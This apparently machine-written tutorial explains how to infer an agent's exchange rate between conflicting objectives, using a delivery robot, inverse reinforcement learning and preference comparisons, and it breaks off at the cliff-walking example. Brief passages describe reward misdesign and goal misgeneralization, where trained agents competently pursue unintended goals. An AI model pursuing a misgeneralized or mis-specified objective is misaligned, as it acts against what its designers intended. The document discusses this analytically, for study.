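# How to infer and explain the way an agent trades off conflicting reward objectives

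## What it means for an agent to trade one objective against another

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a machine or program that observes its situation and chooses what to do. Most agents that do practical work have several objectives. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive soon and avoid running into people. When the quickest route is also the riskiest, the robot must accept a loss on one objective to gain on the other. People who build, buy or regulate such machines often want to know the trade-off rate, which is how much of one objective the agent gives up for a given gain on another. They can sometimes read this rate from the program, but more often they have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or get it from an explanation. Both approaches require a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback.

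A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its action in each situation. A reward function gives the agent a number for each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole task, such as one delivery. Chance affects most tasks, so the same policy can bring a good return one day and a bad one the next. Designers therefore train or program the agent to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Engineers in planning and control prefer to speak of costs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a cost is a reward multiplied by minus one, so both terms describe the same problem.

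When an agent has several objectives, its feedback starts out as a vector, a list with one number per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that two vectors, unlike two single numbers, may have no obvious order. For example, one may be better on time and the other on collisions. Designers usually solve this with a weighted sum. They multiply each objective by a weight and add the results, which gives the agent a single reward to maximise.

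### Three routes for a delivery robot

Take a robot that carries parcels across a building by one of three routes. The direct route takes 10 minutes and leads to a collision with probability 0.04. The detour takes 15 minutes, with probability 0.01. The long way takes 25 minutes and never leads to a collision. The robot minimises

cost = minutes + w × expected number of collisions,

so that a minute has weight 1 and a collision has weight w. With at most one collision per trip, the expected number is simply the probability. As a reward function, this means −1 for every minute and −w for a collision. At w = 500 a clean run by the direct route returns −10 and a run with a collision −510, and the expected return is 0.96 × (−10) + 0.04 × (−510) = −30, a cost of 30 minutes.

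| Route | Minutes | Collision probability | Cost at w = 100 | Cost at w = 500 | Cost at w = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.04 | **14** | 30 | 90 |
| Detour | 15 | 0.01 | 16 | **20** | 35 |
| Long way | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | **25** |

All three routes are Pareto-optimal: for none of them is there another that is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A fourth route of 20 minutes with probability 0.02 would fail the test, because the detour beats it on both counts, and no positive w would ever select it. Among the three that pass, the choice depends on w. The direct route and the detour cost the same when 10 + 0.04w = 15 + 0.01w, which gives w = 5/0.03, or about 167. The detour and the long way cost the same when 15 + 0.01w = 25, which gives w = 10/0.01 = 1,000. These are the robot's indifference points. Below 167 it goes direct, between 167 and 1,000 it takes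 the detour, and above 1,000 it takes the long way. (Direct and long way break even at w = 375, but there the detour is cheaper than both, so this point never affects the choice.)

The exchange rate is how much of one objective the agent will give up for one unit of another. In this example it is w, measured in minutes per collision avoided. At w = 500, the robot accepts up to 500 minutes of delay for each collision avoided, or 5 minutes for each 0.01 reduction in collision probability. Switching from the direct route to the detour adds 167 minutes per collision avoided, and switching from the detour to the long way adds 1,000. A robot with w = 500 therefore makes the first switch but not the second.

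Behaviour therefore changes in jumps. Doubling w from 100 to 200 cuts the collision probability by three quarters, but doubling it again to 400 changes nothing. Hayes and colleagues warn designers that doubling an objective's weight will not necessarily produce twice as much of the outcome they want.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) give a similar example in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. They planned routes for an indoor robot that minimised a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. In one illustration, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the routes differ in nothing else, the robot's exchange rate must be at least 5/0.4 = 12.5 minutes per collision. The next section discusses how far choices can narrow this range.

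### Why a weight needs its units

Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total, so if the unit changes, the weight has to change too. Suppose the robot's clock measures time in seconds. The direct route now takes 600 seconds and the detour 900, and the designer must set w = 30,000 to keep a rate of 500 minutes per collision. Every cost is then sixty times larger, but the ranking of the routes and the trade-off stay the same. If the designer leaves the weight at 500, the robot trades at 500 seconds per collision, a little over 8 minutes, and takes the direct route.

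Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also doesn't change any of the agent's choices. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes this geometrically, treating the weights as a vector whose direction matters but whose length does not. With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights needs to be determined.

Many designers scale their weights to add up to 1. At w = 100, the scaled weights are about 0.01 for a minute and 0.99 for a collision. The collision weight is so much larger because a collision is a large unit and a minute is a small one. It doesn't mean that the robot is 99% concerned with safety, since the robot with these weights takes the riskiest route.

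Some objectives have no natural unit. Sukkerd and colleagues assigned penalty points to intrusiveness but did not report the expected total, because a sum of arbitrary points has no clear meaning for a user. Their robot instead reports how many stops on its route are "somewhat intrusive". An exchange rate in minutes per penalty point is also unclear to a user who doesn't know what earns a point.

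### Limits, priorities and conflicts that vanish

An agent can also settle a conflict without an exchange rate, for example by obeying a hard limit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) treats a limit as a set of forbidden situations, and any course of events that enters one is invalid whatever reward it would have earned. In its example, drivers weigh distance against scenery differently but all obey the same speed limit. If the delivery robot must keep its collision probability at or below 0.02, it rules out the direct route and takes the detour, the faster of the remaining two. A robot with w = 500 also takes the detour, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. Suppose building work then lengthens the detour and the long way to 60 minutes each. For the robot with w = 500, the weighted totals are now 30 for the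 direct route, 65 for the detour and 60 for the long way, so it takes the direct route, which has the lowest total. The robot with the limit still avoids that route. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a large enough reward for the task can outweigh any finite penalty but not a prohibition.

A strict priority order differs from both. A robot that puts safety first and uses time only to break ties takes the long way, and so does a robot with w = 2,000. But if the long way took five hours, the second robot would switch to the detour, which would have a cost of 35 against 300 for the long way. The first robot would still take the long way, because it won't accept even a tiny increase in collision risk, however much time that would save.

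Finally, the objectives may not conflict. If a new corridor takes 9 minutes and never leads to a collision, every robot described so far will use it, whatever its weights, limits or priorities, so we can't learn anything about a robot's exchange rate from that choice. Sukkerd and colleagues account for this in their explanations, which first establish whether the objectives compete in a given case and describe a trade-off only if they do.

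### The rate wanted, the rate written and the rate acted on

So far the robot has had one exchange rate, but in practice there are three candidates, and treating them as one causes much confusion. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what a designer wants a system to do (the ideal specification), the objective the designer builds into it (the design specification) and what the system then does (the revealed specification). The same distinction applies to trade-offs. The designer may want 500 minutes per collision, the reward function may imply 8 because of the earlier confusion of seconds with minutes, and the trained robot may behave as if the rate were different from both.

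The written rate can differ from the wanted one even when the units are right. Knox and colleagues list two common faults. A designer who leaves an objective out has given it a weight of zero. A designer who counts the same harm twice has raised its weight. For example, if a collision carries a penalty of 500 and a separate repair penalty worth 200 minutes, the written rate is 700. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward functions for self-driving cars had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, a process that never requires anyone to state the rate they want. The error can be large. In seven of nine published driving reward functions, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than leaving the car parked.

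Training a language model to translate can go wrong in the same way. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for the sum of two automatic scores, one for the accuracy of its Japanese and one for the readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the new translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Ichihara and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which gives more weight to whichever reward varies more. Yet the sum of the scores rose from 1.32 to 1.50, so the model did improve on the reward it was given. The problem was that adding the scores traded one point of readability for one point of accuracy, a rate nobody had deliberately chosen. Their remedy divides each score by its standard deviation before adding. This also sets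 an exchange rate, one standard deviation for one standard deviation, but with it the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

There may also be no single desired rate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) observes that training fixes one set of weights, whereas the right trade-off can differ between users, settings and times. A robot should probably use a different w in a hospital corridor at noon than in an empty warehouse at night.

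The gap between the written rate and the rate the agent acts on arises in training. The translation experiment used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of groups of two attempts, where rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same signal, −0.71 for the worse attempt and +0.71 for the better. The signal therefore doesn't reflect how far apart the two rewards are.

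This would badly distort the delivery robot's trade-off. If each attempt by the direct route is paired with one by the detour, the direct route wins by at least 5 minutes unless it alone leads to a collision, which happens in about 4 pairs out of 100. Training would push the robot towards the direct route in the other 96 pairs and away from it just as hard in those 4, so a collision penalty of a million minutes would have the same effect as a penalty of ten. Larger groups reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues propose standardising each objective separately and then applying the weights. The weight w would then affect training again, but in different units. With pairs of this kind, the robot would abandon the direct route at a weight of 33, rather than the 167 given by the cost formula.

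A trained model whose behaviour stays the same when its weights change may still be following them. Liu and colleagues trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems correctly and in fewer than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of over-long answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. They conclude that changing the weights does not reliably change behaviour when one objective is much easier than the other. But the delivery robot also stays on the detour from w = 167 to w = 1,000, and it follows its weights exactly. Their figures allow a rough check. Under their method, the model reached 53.1% accuracy with 0.2% over-long answers; when they gave the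 length reward only for correct answers, it reached 57.7% with 12.3%. By the original weighted sum, the second result is better only when the length weight is below 4.6/12.1, or 0.38. If these had been the only two behaviours available, a model that followed its weights exactly would also have behaved the same way at 0.75 and 0.5 and changed at 0.25.

Stronger evidence comes from cases where behaviour runs against the weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this in language models trained to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. Changing the weights on different aspects of quality did not steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at all, and only partly steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some trade-offs kept the same direction even under weights designed to reverse them, apparently because training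 drifted towards simpler output whatever the weights. The two models differ in both size and family, so it is unclear why one was easier to steer.

An agent can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward function. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that perform well in training and then competently pursue something else in new surroundings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a standard example, in which an agent learned to fetch a coin that always lay in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent went to the wrong spot just as skilfully. Similarly, a delivery robot trained in a building where all the safe corridors are carpeted might learn to take longer routes to stay on carpet. Its choices in that building would fit a rate of 500 minutes per collision, and the error would show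 only in a building with different floors.

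## Inferring the exchange rate from what an agent does

An observer who cannot read the delivery robot's program can still learn about its exchange rate by watching where it goes. Suppose all three routes are open and the robot takes the detour. If it minimises a weighted sum and makes no mistakes, this one trip shows that its rate, w, lies between the two indifference points. Choosing the detour over the direct route means w is at least 167, and choosing it over the long way means w is at most 1,000. Watching the robot repeat the trip doesn't narrow this range, because every rate within it leads to the same route.

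Offering the robot different options can narrow the range. Suppose its rate w is 240, which the observer doesn't know. If the observer closes the detour for a day, the robot has to choose between the direct route and the long way, which are equally good at w = 375. It goes direct, so w is at most 375. The observer then reopens the detour, closes the other two routes and opens a new corridor where collisions are impossible and a timed door sets the length of the trip. A trip of m minutes through the corridor is as good as the detour when m = 15 + 0.01w, or w = 100 × (m − 15). The robot takes the corridor when the trip is 17 minutes and the detour when it is 18, so w is between 200 and 300.

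| Routes open | Indifference point | Robot takes | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, detour, long way | 167 and 1,000 | Detour | 167 to 1,000 |
| Direct, long way | 375 | Direct | 167 to 375 |
| Detour, safe trip of 18 minutes | 300 | Detour | 167 to 300 |
| Detour, safe trip of 17 minutes | 200 | Safe trip | 200 to 300 |

A test helps only if its indifference point lies within the range of w that earlier choices haven't ruled out. A safe trip of 40 minutes would tie with the detour at w = 2,500, and the observer already knows that this robot will refuse such a trip. Putting the indifference point in the middle of the remaining range halves that range with each choice, so ten choices would narrow the original range of 167 to 1,000 to a width of less than one minute per collision.

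The bounds also depend on the robot and the observer using the same risk estimates. If the robot estimated the direct route's collision probability at 0.02 instead of 0.04, its preference for the detour would imply a w of at least 500.

### Speed limits and the value of a life

Economists have applied the same reasoning to governments. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In states that did so, drivers saved time but more people died, much as the robot saves time but has more collisions when it goes direct. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimates that the higher limit raised speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours, a little over 14 years, for each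 additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

This figure is an upper bound on the value that the adopting states placed on a life. They accepted the exchange, so they must have valued the 125,000 hours at least as highly as the life. A state that valued a life at $500,000 and one that valued it at $1.5 million would both have raised the limit. Similarly, a robot that chose the direct route over the detour would show only that its w is at most 167.

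A lower bound has to come from states that rejected the higher limit. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore modeled a state as adopting the higher limit if its savings per death exceed the value it places on a life, and used the differences between states to estimate that value. The working-paper version, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), reports that most of the estimates fell below $1.54 million but were very imprecise. The published version also describes them as imprecise, so the study gives an upper bound but no reliable lower bound.

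Even the ceiling is uncertain. Its sampling error is about a third of its value, or $0.5 million. If that is a standard error, a conventional 95% interval runs from about $0.5 million to $2.6 million. The ceiling also depends on the dollar value assigned to drivers' time. If drivers value an hour on the road at half their wage, it drops to $0.77 million. The states also had to guess the effects in advance. If legislators expected half as many extra deaths, they thought they were gaining 250,000 hours per life, and we could infer only that they valued a life at less than $3.1 million.

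These assumptions matter when someone compares the revealed rate with an official one. Vox compared the $1.54 million with the $7.4 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used for a life, and concluded that by the agency's standard the higher limits were a big net loss. The difference is too large for inflation to explain, but we can't tell from it whether the states valued lives less than the agency did or underestimated the danger.

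### Yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty

Doctors, judges and border officials often have to make yes-or-no decisions without knowing which answer is right. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study what an observer can learn from such decisions. They build on inverse decision theory, which earlier researchers had applied to doctors' treatment choices. Their main example is an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

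The doctor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, which means treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, costs a. A miss, which means failing to treat a patient who is, costs b. Let q be the probability of a heart attack given the patient's records and test results. Treating then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × a, and not treating has an expected cost of q × b. The doctor should treat when

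(1 − q) × a < q × b, which is the same as q > a/(a + b).

An observer can therefore calculate the ratio of the two costs from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor treats when the probability is 20% or higher, a/(a + b) = 0.2, so b = 4a. This doctor will accept up to four unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed heart attack.

The derivation sets the loss from a correct decision to zero, but the result holds without this assumption. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only the ratio of the two errors' extra losses matters, where an error's extra loss is its loss minus that of the correct decision. The threshold is therefore the only unknown number.

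The rule also works for the delivery robot. Suppose it reaches a blind corner and can either wait 2 minutes for the corridor to clear or drive on and collide with probability q. Waiting loses 2 minutes and driving on loses the equivalent of q × w minutes on average, so the robot waits when q is above 2/w. If it starts waiting when q reaches 1%, its exchange rate w is 200 minutes per collision.

Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can find the threshold to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions. Here log is the natural logarithm and p measures how densely cases fall around the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 185 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. For the doctor who treats patients whose probability is 20% or higher, this puts b between about 3.5a and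 4.6a. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 1,845 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

Now suppose the doctor had a perfect test for heart attacks. Every doctor would treat the patients who tested positive and no others, whether they considered a miss four or forty times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then no longer identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value. Laidlaw and Russell give a similar example about quarantine. Any government would release a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test. It has to weigh freedom of movement against public health only when a traveller has symptoms and no test result.

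They conclude that uncertain decisions reveal more about preferences than clear ones, because when either choice might be wrong, the doctor has to weigh one error against the other. But uncertainty alone isn't enough, since the informative cases are those close to the indifference point, as with the robot's routes. If a doctor with a threshold of 20% sees only patients whose probabilities lie between 45% and 55%, the doctor treats them all, and the observer learns only that the threshold is no higher than 45%.

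Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A patient whose full record implies a 60% chance of a heart attack might seem to have a 15% chance based on those two readings, and a doctor with a 20% threshold would send the patient home. An observer who used the full record would wrongly conclude that the threshold was above 60% and that the doctor considered a miss less serious than a false alarm. If the observer knows which readings the doctor uses, they can recalculate each probability from those readings alone, and the same number of decisions is then enough.

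An observer who doesn't know which information the doctor ignores has to infer that from the decisions too. Laidlaw and Russell then need an extra technical condition, and their bound on the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, without specifying how they fall short, no amount of data is enough to determine the threshold.

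An observer can use the same approach to compare an agent's trade-offs across groups by estimating a separate threshold for each group. If a doctor's treatment threshold were 20% for insured patients and 33% for uninsured patients, a miss would count as much as four false alarms for an insured patient but only two for an uninsured one.

Applying any of these theorems requires information that an observer may not have. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how likely a heart attack is for each set of symptoms, but concede that this is rarely true in practice. They also assume that people minimise expected cost, although behavioural economists have proposed other accounts of how people decide under risk.

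### From single choices to whole policies

Most agents act in many small steps, and a step that looks bad on its own can lead to a better position later. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from whole sequences of actions. Researchers commonly assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum like the robot's. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its expected totals for each objective. For a robot that always takes the detour, these totals are 15 minutes and 0.01 collisions.

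Write μ(π) for the list of expected totals under a policy π, and θ for the list of weights. The observed policy π is optimal for the weights θ if

θ · μ(π) ≥ θ · μ(π′) for every other policy π′,

where the dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. Each rival policy rules out the weights under which it would have done better than the observed one. The weights that remain are all consistent with the agent's behaviour. For the robot that takes the detour, they are the rates from 167 to 1,000.

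With more objectives, the bounds on one weight can depend on another. Suppose the detour passes two private offices, the other routes pass none, and the robot treats passing each office as being as bad as v extra minutes of travel. The detour beats the direct route if 0.03w − 2v ≥ 5, and it beats the long way if 0.01w + 2v ≤ 10. If v can't be negative, the pairs (w, v) that satisfy both conditions form a triangle with corners at (167, 0), (1,000, 0) and (375, 3.125). The robot's choice of the detour therefore implies that it would accept at most about 3 extra minutes to avoid passing an office. If the observer learns from another source that w is 200, this limit falls to half a minute.

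A realistic task allows too many policies to compare one by one. Shah and colleagues describe a standard alternative, in which the observer looks for weights whose optimal policy produces the same expected totals as the observed behaviour. They point out that many reward functions can pass this test, including one that gives zero for everything. The next section deals with this problem.

### Agents that sometimes choose the worse option

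So far the robot has always taken the route with the lowest cost, but real agents are less consistent. If the robot takes the detour on most days and the direct route on some, its choices, taken literally, imply that w is both at least 167 and at most 167, and therefore exactly 167, however rarely the robot goes direct.

The usual solution is a noisy-choice model, in which the agent takes better options more often but not always. In the version that Shah and colleagues use, known as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For the robot's three routes we can write this as

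probability of a route ∝ exp(−β × cost).

The noise parameter β determines how strongly cost affects the choice. At β = 0 the robot picks a route at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the lowest-cost one. The log-odds of one route over another (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the difference in their costs.

Suppose that in 1,000 trips the robot takes the detour about 615 times, the direct route 373 times and the long way 11 times. The log-odds are then about 0.5 for the detour over the direct route and about 4 for the detour over the long way. The cost differences are 0.03w − 5 and 10 − 0.01w, which gives two equations:

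β × (0.03w − 5) = 0.5

β × (10 − 0.01w) = 4

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes β and leaves (0.03w − 5)/(10 − 0.01w) = 1/8, so w = 200. At this rate, the detour is better than the direct route by the equivalent of 1 minute and better than the long way by the equivalent of 8 minutes. Either equation then gives β = 0.5.

The robot's inconsistency makes the inference more precise. Perfect choices among the same three routes gave a range from 167 to 1,000, whereas noisy choices give a single estimate, because how often the robot takes each inferior route shows how much worse it considers that route. With 1,000 trips, random variation in the counts would leave w between roughly 190 and 210. But this precision depends on the model's assumption that the robot's lapses depend only on how much worse each route is, which would be false if, say, a faulty sensor often hid the entrance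 to the detour. Laidlaw and Russell object to noisy-choice models because such models cannot represent people who err systematically.

For longer tasks, a computer finds the weights by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it until the totals the model predicts match the observed totals. In the example, the robot averages 13.2 minutes and 0.021 collisions per trip. If the computer starts with w = 100 and β = 0.5, the model predicts 11.4 minutes and 0.032 collisions. The predicted trips are too short and have too many collisions, so the computer lowers the penalty on minutes and raises the penalty on collisions.

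Shah and colleagues' formula has no separate β, because scaling the weights has the same effect as changing β. In the example, the fitted weights are −0.5 per minute and −100 per collision, so the exchange rate is 200 minutes per collision. Doubling both weights would leave this rate unchanged but describe a robot that makes fewer mistakes.

### Learning weights from comparisons

Researchers can infer a person's trade-off by asking them which of two examples of behaviour is better, instead of watching an agent act. They usually do this to train a machine to follow that trade-off. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, the noisy-choice model with two options.

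In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) used comparisons to adapt a simulated household robot to its user. They first trained a single policy that takes a list of weights as input, so changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour without further training. They then had to infer at most five weights for each user. They tried demonstrations, comparisons and written instructions, and comparisons worked best. Users compared either two individual trips or two groups of trips, where the robot had followed the same weights throughout each group. Each answer about groups rules out part of the space of possible weights. In tests with people, group comparisons were 17.8% more effective than individual pairs, and Hwang and colleagues note that the differences between groups are easier to see.

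Comparing groups of trips also seems better when one of the objectives concerns a rare event, such as the delivery robot's collisions. A single recorded trip either includes a collision or doesn't. A researcher using individual trips to locate a rate of 200 minutes per collision would have to compare a 10-minute trip that ends in a collision with a safe trip of about 210 minutes. No robot in this building would make a trip that long. A large enough group of trips shows how often collisions happen, so the user can judge realistic differences in risk.

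In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) ask a teacher which of two stretches of behaviour is better under a set of weights stated in each question. From the answers they learn a separate reward for each objective, such as speed or safety in driving, and they use these rewards to train a policy that accepts any weights. The method doesn't learn the exchange rate, because the weights in each question already set it.

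Mu and colleagues tested this method on three benchmark games, an energy-storage task and a simulated three-lane highway. For comparison, they trained the same kind of policy on the true reward. They measured the average weighted return over many random weights and the hypervolume, which grows as a method finds better and more varied trade-offs. In the games, the learned rewards gave an average return close to that from the true reward, but in one game, about gathering resources, the hypervolume was lower. On the energy task, the learned rewards gave a higher average return and an equal hypervolume, and on the highway both measures were higher.

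Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward outperformed the true one on the highway because the policy trained on the true reward initially focused on speed, drove aggressively and then had to relearn after collisions. If so, the learned reward made training easier but didn't contain better information about the trade-off. The teacher in these experiments was a program that calculated every answer from the true reward without error, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people, who make mistakes and may not be able to judge behaviour under weights that aren't their own.

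People may also be unable to say which of two options is better. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, observe that researchers commonly discard such cases as irrational, and propose to learn from them instead. In their theoretical model, a person can prefer either option, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable. The person is more likely to call them incomparable when the gaps between the options differ more from one objective to another.

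For someone who trades at 200 minutes per collision, the detour takes 5 minutes longer than the direct route, but its lower collision risk is worth 6 minutes. The detour is better by only 1 minute overall, and each route is better on one objective, so the person is likely to answer "incomparable". The safe 9-minute corridor from the earlier example would be better than the direct route on both objectives, so the person would probably prefer it outright.

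Drago and colleagues then ask what unlimited answers of this kind would reveal. If the comparisons are varied enough and the model is correct, the answers determine the person's total score for every option, however many objectives there are. An observer could therefore recover the overall rate at which the person trades minutes for collisions. The separate scores for each objective are harder to recover. With two objectives, the answers do not determine which score belongs to which objective or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same answers.

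This matters if a designer wants to reweight the learned scores for a different user. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, every policy obtained by reweighting the learned scores is still Pareto-optimal for the person's true objectives if both weights are positive. With three objectives, this holds only when the weights are close to equal, and for other weights the policy may fall short of Pareto-optimality by a limited amount. They describe the guarantees for more than three objectives as vacuous. Allowing "incomparable" answers also makes the fitting harder, because an algorithm that improves its estimate step by step can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.

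### Several demonstrators with different weights

All of these methods become unreliable if an observer treats several agents as one. Suppose the building has two delivery robots, one with w = 100 and one with w = 2,000, and the observer has a single log of their trips. Half the trips use the direct route, half use the long way, and none use the detour. No single exchange rate can explain this, because the direct route and the long way tie only at w = 375, where the detour has a lower total penalty than either. If the observer fits the noisy-choice model without allowing negative penalties, the best fit sets the penalties for both time and collisions to zero. The model then predicts that a robot takes each route a third of the time, including the detour, which neither robot uses.

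Shah and colleagues developed a method for such mixed data. The observer specifies how many types of agent there are, and the computer starts with a guess at each type's weights. It calculates how likely each sequence of actions is to have come from each type, then refits each type's weights, giving more influence to the sequences that probably belong to it. It repeats these two steps several times. In the log of the two robots, this could separate the direct trips from the long ones and give a low exchange rate for one group and a high one for the other.

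The method also looks for prohibitions that all the agents share. If the fitted weights imply that agents would often enter a place, but none ever does, a ban would explain the data better. The method tests each unvisited place and marks it as forbidden if doing so makes the observed behaviour sufficiently more probable.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. They generated ten paths from an agent that likes grass and ten from an agent that likes rocks, with water forbidden to both, and mixed the paths without labels. The method recovered the main preferences, giving one type a positive weight for grass and a negative weight for rocks, and the other type the reverse. It correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but also wrongly marked several ordinary squares that neither agent had visited. More demonstrations reduced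 these errors.

On a smaller grid, Shah and colleagues' method identified forbidden squares with a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. The earlier methods assume that all the demonstrations come from one type of agent, but most of the new method's advantage must come from something other than allowing for several types. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues ran their method on 50 random sets of demonstrations from two types of agent, once allowing for two types and once for only one. The average error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. Allowing for two types also made each observed path only about 3% more probable on average, an improvement that Shah and colleagues call statistically significant.

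The observer must also know the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that the method may combine different agents into one distorted reward function if the number is too low, or split a single kind of behaviour into redundant groups if it is too high.

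## Why the same behaviour can fit several different trade-offs

An observer who sees the delivery robot take the detour can conclude that its exchange rate is between 167 and 1,000 minutes per collision, but only on four assumptions:

- The robot minimises the expected value of a weighted sum.
- The observer knows which routes the robot is aware of and how risky it believes they are.
- The robot is competent, so it reliably finds the route that is best according to its own reward function.
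- Time and collisions are its only objectives.

If any of these is false, a robot whose rate is well outside this range may also take the detour.

### Other reasons to take the detour

The robot may be wrong about the risks. If it believes that the direct route leads to a collision with probability 0.10 instead of 0.04, it prefers the detour whenever 15 + 0.01w is less than 10 + 0.10w, which means w above about 56. A robot with w = 100 would then take the detour, and an observer who used the true probabilities would wrongly infer that w was at least 167. The robot may also not know that the direct route exists. In that case the observer can infer only that w is below 1,000, and even a robot that ignored collisions would take the detour.

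The robot may also care about more than the average cost. An agent's risk attitude is how it treats the spread of possible outcomes. So far the robot has been risk-neutral, which means that only the average matters to it. At w = 90, a risk-neutral robot goes direct, because the expected cost is 13.6 minutes for the direct route and 15.9 for the detour. A cautious robot with the same w might instead minimise the average cost of its worst 10% of trips. This measure is called conditional value at risk, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) describes it. Out of 100 trips by the direct route, the worst ten are 4 with a collision, which cost 100 minutes each, and 6 without, which cost 10 each, for an average of 46. For the detour, the worst ten are 1 trip at 105 minutes and 9 at 15, for an average of 24. The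 long way always costs 25, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

If a route's collision probability is at most 10%, all its collisions fall within the worst tenth of trips, where they are ten times as common as they are overall. The cautious robot therefore minimizes minutes + 10 × probability × w. With w = 90, it makes exactly the same choices among such routes as a risk-neutral robot with w = 900, however long the observer watches. A risk-neutral robot with w = 90 would also make these choices if it believed every collision was ten times as likely as it is.

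Caution and pessimism overlap in this way for a large class of agents. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues study coherent risk metrics in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. These metrics are rules for turning an uncertain cost into a single number, such as the average cost over the worst 10% of outcomes. The rules must meet four conditions. One is that an option that costs less in every outcome can't count as riskier. By a known theorem, an agent that follows any of these rules acts as if it had a set of probability estimates and judged each option by the estimate that makes it look worst.

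Finally, the observer's list of objectives may be incomplete. Suppose the detour passes a charging pad and the robot treats the charge as worth 3 minutes. At w = 100, the detour then counts as 13 minutes and the direct route as 14.

All four robots in this table take the detour, but only the top one has a rate in the range the observer would infer. The costs are the ones each robot uses to choose.

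| Robot | True w | Direct | Detour | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four assumptions | 500 | 30 | **20** | 25 |
| Believes the direct route's collision probability is 0.10 | 100 | 20 | **16** | 25 |
| Minimises the average of its worst 10% of trips | 90 | 46 | **24** | 25 |
| Values a charging pad on the detour at 3 minutes | 100 | 14 | **13** | 25 |

### Competence and the cliff-walking task

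An apparent preference can also come from the way an agent learned. A standard example is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between the corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff. A safer path along the far side of the grid takes 17 steps.

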